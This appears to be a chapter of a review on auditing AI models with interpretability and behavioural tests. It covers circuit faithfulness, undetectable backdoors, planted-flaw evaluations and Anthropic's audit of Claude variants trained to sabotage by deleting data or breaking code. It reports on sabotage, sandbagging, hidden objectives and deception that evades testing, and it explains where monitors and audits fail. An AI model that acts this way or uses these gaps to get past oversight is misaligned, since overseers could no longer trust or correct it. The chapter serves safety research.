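Ordinary discovery methods are bad at finding dormant backups and components that oppose the behaviour. Removing a dormant backup doesn't weaken the behaviour, and removing an opposing component strengthens it, so pruning tends to remove both. Conmy and colleagues recovered the IOI circuit's opposing heads only with very small thresholds, which also keep many more edges to examine. Running several discovery algorithms may not help much if they all optimise the same metric, because they will tend to miss the same components.

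### Failures hidden by the average

A circuit can also match the model well on most prompts and badly on a few. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits matched the model worst. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. It then calculated the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all million pairs, with zero meaning a perfect match.

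| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Many of the IOI circuit's worst failures involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Their prompts included only eight objects, so the circuit may have other weaknesses. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacement values came from the same corrupted prompt, which pushed the circuit towards a parameter called "file".

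The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. The test was harder than usual for all three circuits, because the corrupted prompts could differ from the originals in much more than the relevant detail.

Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit's score, measured by logit gap, varied widely between prompts. Some prompts scored thousands of per cent, and the circuit did consistently better with one order of the names than with the other. An average of 87% therefore combines prompts where the circuit produces too small a gap with prompts where it produces too large a gap.

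The prompts might also share a feature that hides a fault. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the correct name two or three times. The usual explanation of the circuit predicts that this repetition should make the circuit worse at the task. The full model did become worse, but the circuit remained nearly perfect, so its faithfulness was far above 100%.

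Such exceptions could be the most important cases for a safety audit. A part of the model that acts only when a kiss comes up is harmless, but a backdoor would affect the average score just as little.

### Successive accounts of one small network

Checking the roles that researchers assign to components is even harder. Several teams have tried to explain how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, which is a set of operations where doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and has to name the one that results from combining them.

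*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix ρ, multiplies the matrices for x and y, and compares the product with each possible answer z:

score(z) = tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹))

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it is largest here when z is the right answer.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offered a different explanation, in which neurons sort the reorderings into blocks called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. When the right answer lies outside a neuron's block, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers outside that block.

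In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts were right about individual neurons but that neither fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the network performs the multiplication step. The coset account was too loose, because a network could fit much of its description and still give wrong answers. In the new account, each matrix rearranges a fixed set of vectors that the network has learned, which explains both earlier observations.

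The coset account had also passed a series of causal experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network they knew could not work as the account described, and got results in the same direction. Passing the experiments was therefore only weak evidence for the account.

They used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then allows for every way the real network might differ. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than it takes to try every input. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of 100 networks trained on the reorderings of five objects. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from the explanation.

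A failed guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the program may allow for larger errors than actually occur. The coset account described real properties of the neurons, but without the test, the researchers might not have noticed that they understood only about half of their networks.

The theory has continued to develop. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) derives an approximate formula for the output when a network has learned all the relevant representations equally well:

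score(z) ∝ 2·[z = xy] + [z = x²] + [z = y²] + constant

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The network should therefore score the right answer highest, with smaller "ghost" peaks at the results of doing x twice or y twice. Researchers can check this prediction without agreeing on a label for any neuron.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that interpretability findings need audits of their own, since both early accounts had passed peer review. These networks had one hidden layer, and researchers could test every possible input in a few seconds, so labels for the parts of a large language model are likely to be less reliable. Still, an auditor could have used either early account to recognise the same neurons again, which is all that some detectors need.

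### Checks an auditor can run

Auditors who can bring out the suspected behaviour can do several things to find faults in its circuit:

- Extract the circuit at least three times from fresh prompts, and keep the edges that most runs find. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five runs for models with a billion or more parameters. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, so this could be very expensive for a frontier model.
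- Test the circuit with only its selected edges, then repeat the test with another kind of replacement value. If two candidates swap places, the score is a poor reason to choose either.
- Disable the circuit in the full model. If the behaviour continues, look for components whose effect has grown.
- Change the wording, names and subject of the prompts, and investigate scores far above 100% as well as low ones.
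- Read the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most, because they may have something in common that suggests what is missing.

Auditors can calculate how many random prompts they need to set an upper limit on the 95th percentile of divergence. The chance that all n prompts fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^n, which is just under 5% for n = 59. The largest divergence among 59 prompts is therefore an upper limit, with 95% confidence. That limit may be far too high, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that auditors need 1,282 prompts for a tighter one. Neither limit covers the worst 5% of prompts, or prompts of a kind that the auditors didn't sample.

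To check a label, auditors should look for an experiment that would give a different result if the label were wrong. They can also run the experiment on a model for which they know the label is false, as Wu and colleagues did. If the label passes there too, the experiment can't support the label.

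## When is finding nothing evidence that a model is safe?

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a flaw had there been one. An auditor can report a backdoor after finding just one component of it, but after finding nothing, the auditor has to estimate how likely the search was to miss something. Nobody can yet make that estimate with much confidence for searches inside large models. Critics of interpretability worry about false assurance, in which a developer releases a dangerous model because a partial search found nothing.

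It is hard to say how much of a model auditors would have to understand before finding nothing was good evidence that the model was safe. Even 99% might not be enough. Yu and colleagues disabled a backdoor by switching off 0.42% of a model's units, and all of those units could have been in the 1% that auditors didn't understand.

If auditors understood 99.9% of a model, one option would be to run only that part and discard the rest, whether or not it was dangerous. This would work in principle, but current explanations are far from good enough. The best-known circuit retains 87% of one narrow effect in a small model from 2019.

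### Checking a thousand features

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a team might mislead itself. After safety training, the team tests the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. But the team never tested features with harmless descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

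The example is hypothetical, but something similar could easily have happened with the Llama model that learned to exploit reward models. The feature that linked its odd habits responds mainly to technical and scientific text in the original Llama, so a team choosing features by their usual meaning would probably have left it out.

The autoencoder is also only a stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can rebuild the model's activations accurately without performing the same computation. The team could therefore conclude, at most, that it found no deceptive mechanism in the autoencoder.

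The stand-in can also be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for paraphrases that changed a model's twenty most active features as much as possible. With one GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the average Jaccard index across layers to 0.37, meaning about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same. When an LLM rewrote the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.13, or about 5 of the 20. In their main example, the features for a request suggest growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they suggest workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

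Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the one-word substitutions. The features were also more stable in newer models. In Gemma 2 2B, about 17 or 18 of the 20 features remained after a one-word change.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that even a complete list of a model's features would not show whether the model is safe. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that merely recognises guns. Deception could also arise from the way harmless parts interact with each other and with the outside world, so there may be no dangerous part to find. This is a good argument against certifying a model by listing its features. It matters less to an auditor who only wants a warning sign, because a feature can be a warning sign without being dangerous in itself.

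The critique is equally sceptical of a more modest idea from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who suggested that auditors might detect deception by looking at random parts of a model. It quotes Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive AI, arguing that a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be planning to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot needs no plan for what to do in a jungle. An auditor could therefore examine every part of the model beforehand and find no plan, yet the model might still seize power if the chance came.

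Behavioural tests face the same difficulty, and auditors can respond in the same way, by creating the opportunity in a test and examining the model's internals at that moment. They can also keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic's "unsafe and risky code" feature was informative because the researchers were reading it while the model was searching for credentials.

### Short explanations leave out rare cases

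AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that models are too complex to explain fully in terms a person can understand. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. Any explanation short enough to understand therefore has to leave things out, and it will tend to keep the general patterns and lose the rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

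The article also describes the returns from a decade of this research as "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in 2025, and it looks even less fair now that Anthropic has used features to identify real misconduct during training. A detector only has to respond to something that correlates with the flaw, so it can work even if nobody can summarize the whole model in a paragraph.

The complexity argument is much stronger against clean results, because a clean result is supposed to rule out rare cases. It also applies to the article's preferred alternative, representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits. A direction that tracks dishonesty in ordinary examples may miss it in an unusual one. The probes for French recognised French text well but missed the signal that was about to switch the model to French.

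### Behavioural tests can't prove absence either

If internal searches can't prove that a flaw is absent, testing what the model does can't prove it either, according to Seth and Sankarapu (2026) in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that has no hidden objective, so more tests of the same kind don't help.

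They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent investigators can't repeat the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. They compared the requirements of laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, with the access that outside investigators normally get. The two did not fully match in any of their seven main cases, and the mismatch was greatest for claims about hidden objectives and deception.

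Both kinds of search are therefore limited, and the usual reply to the false-assurance argument is to use them together. Barez and colleagues recommend treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A second layer adds little if it misses most of the same models as the first.

Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of flawed models and an internal search misses 60%. If the misses are independent, 24% of flawed models pass both (0.4 × 0.6). If the internal search catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, the search adds nothing and 40% still pass. If it catches exactly the models that the tests missed, none pass. A developer should therefore care less about how many flawed models an internal method catches overall than about how many it catches among those that have passed every other test.

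The published evidence on whether internal methods and behavioural tests make different errors is thin and mixed. In the sandbagging game, they did differ on Cedar, a sandbagging model that the investigators at first cleared based on transcripts and prompting. The deception probe gave Cedar high scores, but it was useless on the other sandbagging model. On AuditBench, the internal tools helped mainly with a group of models on which the best text-only tool already did very well, so a second layer of testing was least needed there.

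### Measuring the miss rate with planted flaws

Auditors can find out how often a search misses flaws by planting some. Researchers train flaws into a set of models, investigators search them without knowing what is there, and somebody counts the misses. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, and the amount is easy to calculate. If the search misses a share m of flawed models, the chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

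m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flawed models, all of them found | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Catching three out of three flawed models is weak evidence that a search is reliable, because a search that misses 63% of flawed models would still catch all three about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that a search misses fewer than 1%, auditors would need to test it on 299 flawed models without a miss, or on 473 if it missed one.

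No tool has come close to identifying the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models. One that did would appear to have a miss rate of at most 5%, but the 56 results would not be independent. The models contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways, and a tool that recognises flattery in one model will probably recognise it in the other three. Counting behaviours instead of models raises the limit to 19%.

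The calculation also assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, but most of the evidence suggests that planted ones are easier. Narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces that broad training mostly doesn't, and Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks mixed into a late stage of ordinary training were usually among the hardest to detect. If auditors find natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, a search that misses 5% of planted flaws will miss 52.5% of natural ones. Planting more flaws of the same kind would make the 5% figure more precise but wouldn't reveal this difference.

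Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by planting flaws in several ways and reporting the worst result as well as the average. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, activation oracles did far better on models trained directly on a quirk than on models that learned it by imitation. An auditor who doesn't know how a natural flaw might have arisen has little reason to assume it would be as easy to find as a directly trained one.

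The test must also include models without flaws, because a search that flags everything will never miss a flaw but can't give a clean result.

### Anthropic's overt saboteurs

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in this way. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They made the training data by instructing a model to sabotage real internal tasks, then removing the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts. One of the three versions was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The test also included two models that were not trained to sabotage.

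An automated agent tested the models in a wide range of situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

The automated agent's own report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, although the agent had found evidence against the other two. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall report left those examples out. The average scores didn't help because all five models, including the sound ones, often misbehaved in milder and more erratic ways.

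An average can hide sabotage. If a model's transcripts typically score 3 out of 10 for misconduct and 1% of them score 10, the average rises by only 0.07. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the agent had marked as bizarre. Someone who read only the agent's summary would have been falsely reassured about two models, even though the transcripts contained proof of the sabotage.

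Three saboteurs are too few to estimate reliably how often such an audit would fail. The audit with a human could still miss up to 63% of similar models, and the agent working alone could miss up to 98%. The test included only two sound models, so the false positive rate could be as high as 78%.

Several things also made the saboteurs easier to catch. Nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage, and some of it spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. The agent could get incriminating statements from them by writing the first words of their answers or reading their private reasoning. A saboteur that only made plausible mistakes would be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare its average performance with that of other models, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

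In one respect the test was harder than a real audit, because the sound models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that version, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone.

This audit examined behaviour rather than circuits, but researchers could use the same design to test a circuit search. They would need many more models, including some whose sabotage is concealed.

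### What a guarantee would need

A mathematical proof could avoid the assumption about planted flaws. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a proof requires for very small networks. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

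The head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Faithfulness tests replace the parts of the model that this explanation leaves out with average values or with values from another prompt. A proof based on the explanation has to assume instead that those parts take the worst possible values, and then count how many answers must still be right.

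| Proof | What it uses | Computation | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing about the mechanism | 2^47 operations | 99.9% |
| Intermediate | The network's three separate paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Short | Nearly all of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Short, with a cruder estimate of some errors | Nearly all of the mechanism | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The second proof separates the network into the part that decides where to attend, the part that copies, and the direct route from input to output. In a network this simple, correct answers on certain inputs with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on more varied inputs. The second proof therefore has far fewer cases to check and takes about four million times less computation.

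The short proofs skip still more cases by assuming, for example, that only a number's size affects how much attention it gets. This is nearly true, but every small departure from it weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the assumption more closely. An auditor with a poor explanation therefore has to accept either a weak guarantee or a much longer proof.

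The longest proof is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows some 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Short proofs have a different problem, which is that worst-case errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each error was small. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so it greatly overestimated the total error and the guarantee was useless. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. A frontier model has many more layers in which errors could build up.

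Even a good guarantee of average accuracy wouldn't rule out a backdoor. The 95.3% guarantee leaves roughly 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and just one of them could be enough to trigger a backdoor. A proof that there is no backdoor would have to cover every input. It would also need an exact definition of the harm, which is easy to give for "names the wrong number" but very hard for "deceives the user".

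Researchers have since proved other kinds of claims. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits that provably stay close to the full model's output for every input within a set distance of chosen examples. In their tests on image models, even a tiny change to the input could make circuits from ordinary discovery methods stop matching the model. But their guarantee doesn't cover inputs further away, such as a trigger that looks nothing like the examples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to search for a counterexample to a circuit explanation, again only within a declared set of inputs.

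Ladner and Althoff applied similar methods to features. In one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the top twenty features would survive every rewording they allowed, even after they retrained the autoencoder to be more stable. Their tools can't yet handle a whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that compact proofs and verified circuits are still limited to small models.

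### Backdoors that no inspection can find

For some backdoors, a clean result is no evidence that the model is safe, however carefully the auditors search. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, summarise a 2022 proof that an attacker can, in some cases, build a model whose backdoor even auditors with all the weights cannot detect without breaking standard cryptography. Such auditors would flag the backdoored model no more often than a sound one.

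The proof is about what a skilled attacker could construct on purpose. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws, so it matters more to someone who receives a model from a stranger than to a developer examining its own model.

Detection can be easier once the trigger appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

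1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and then receives a trigger drawn at random.
2. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
3. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

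One way to defend is to sample the function's answers on other inputs, use them to predict its answer on the suspicious one, and see whether the prediction matches. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has changed very few answers, most samples will contain none of them. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

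1 − c × V × ε

where c is a constant and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. V is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. A defender therefore does well when the functions are simple and the backdoor is rare.

Defence is harder with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, even when the defender has the trigger. Monitoring a model in use avoids the 2022 result, but it has no general guarantee either.

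A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. An attacker who corrupted one particular sum can't know which sums the user will compute instead. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

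The method needs a task with a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear ones and polynomials. Nobody has shown that writing text or code has such a structure. Taylor and colleagues recommend a practical counterpart to the general approach, which is to train every model on correct answers before measuring its abilities, whether or not anyone suspects it of sandbagging.

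### Reporting what the search covered

Several proposals from 2026 would require auditors to say what they did not examine. Barez and colleagues want every report to state what share of the features, behaviours or computations the auditors examined, and with which tools. For example, auditors would write that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that the model has none. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* includes coverage estimates among eight requirements for audits. According to the paper, current methods can't meet two requirements: reliable explanations with measured coverage, and automated circuit discovery at scale.

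Lan and colleagues propose grading the evidence for a circuit from A to E. They also built a tool that uses an LLM to check a written explanation against a list of basic standards. The tool can detect that researchers never reported an important test, but not that the circuit itself is missing a component.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a release should keep a "residual-incomprehension register", a list of what they don't understand about the system and whether each gap matters. The researchers worked through the approach for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they haven't yet tested whether it can reliably measure a real decision-maker's understanding.

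A coverage figure can give false assurance, because the share of a model that auditors have searched can differ from the chance that they would have found a flaw. Suppose they have examined 30% of the components and would recognise any part of a backdoor. If the backdoor has five components scattered at random, they have an 83% chance of finding at least one, as calculated earlier. But the chance is zero if all five are in the kind of place that the method never examines. A report would be more useful if it also included how often the same search had found planted flaws, and how those flaws were planted.

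Seth and Sankarapu have the most detailed plan for checking such reports. An outside investigator would repeat three kinds of internal test on a secure computer, with a fixed limit on computing time: a probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The investigator would publish the result even if the tests failed.

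They accept that this could replace one kind of fragile evidence with another, since a probe can give the same reading twice without measuring the right thing. They argue that three different methods are less likely to all be wrong. If the trial doesn't work, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

The trial would cover only claims that an investigator can test directly, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would leave out the claim that made Seth and Sankarapu worry about behavioural tests, which is that a model has no hidden objective.
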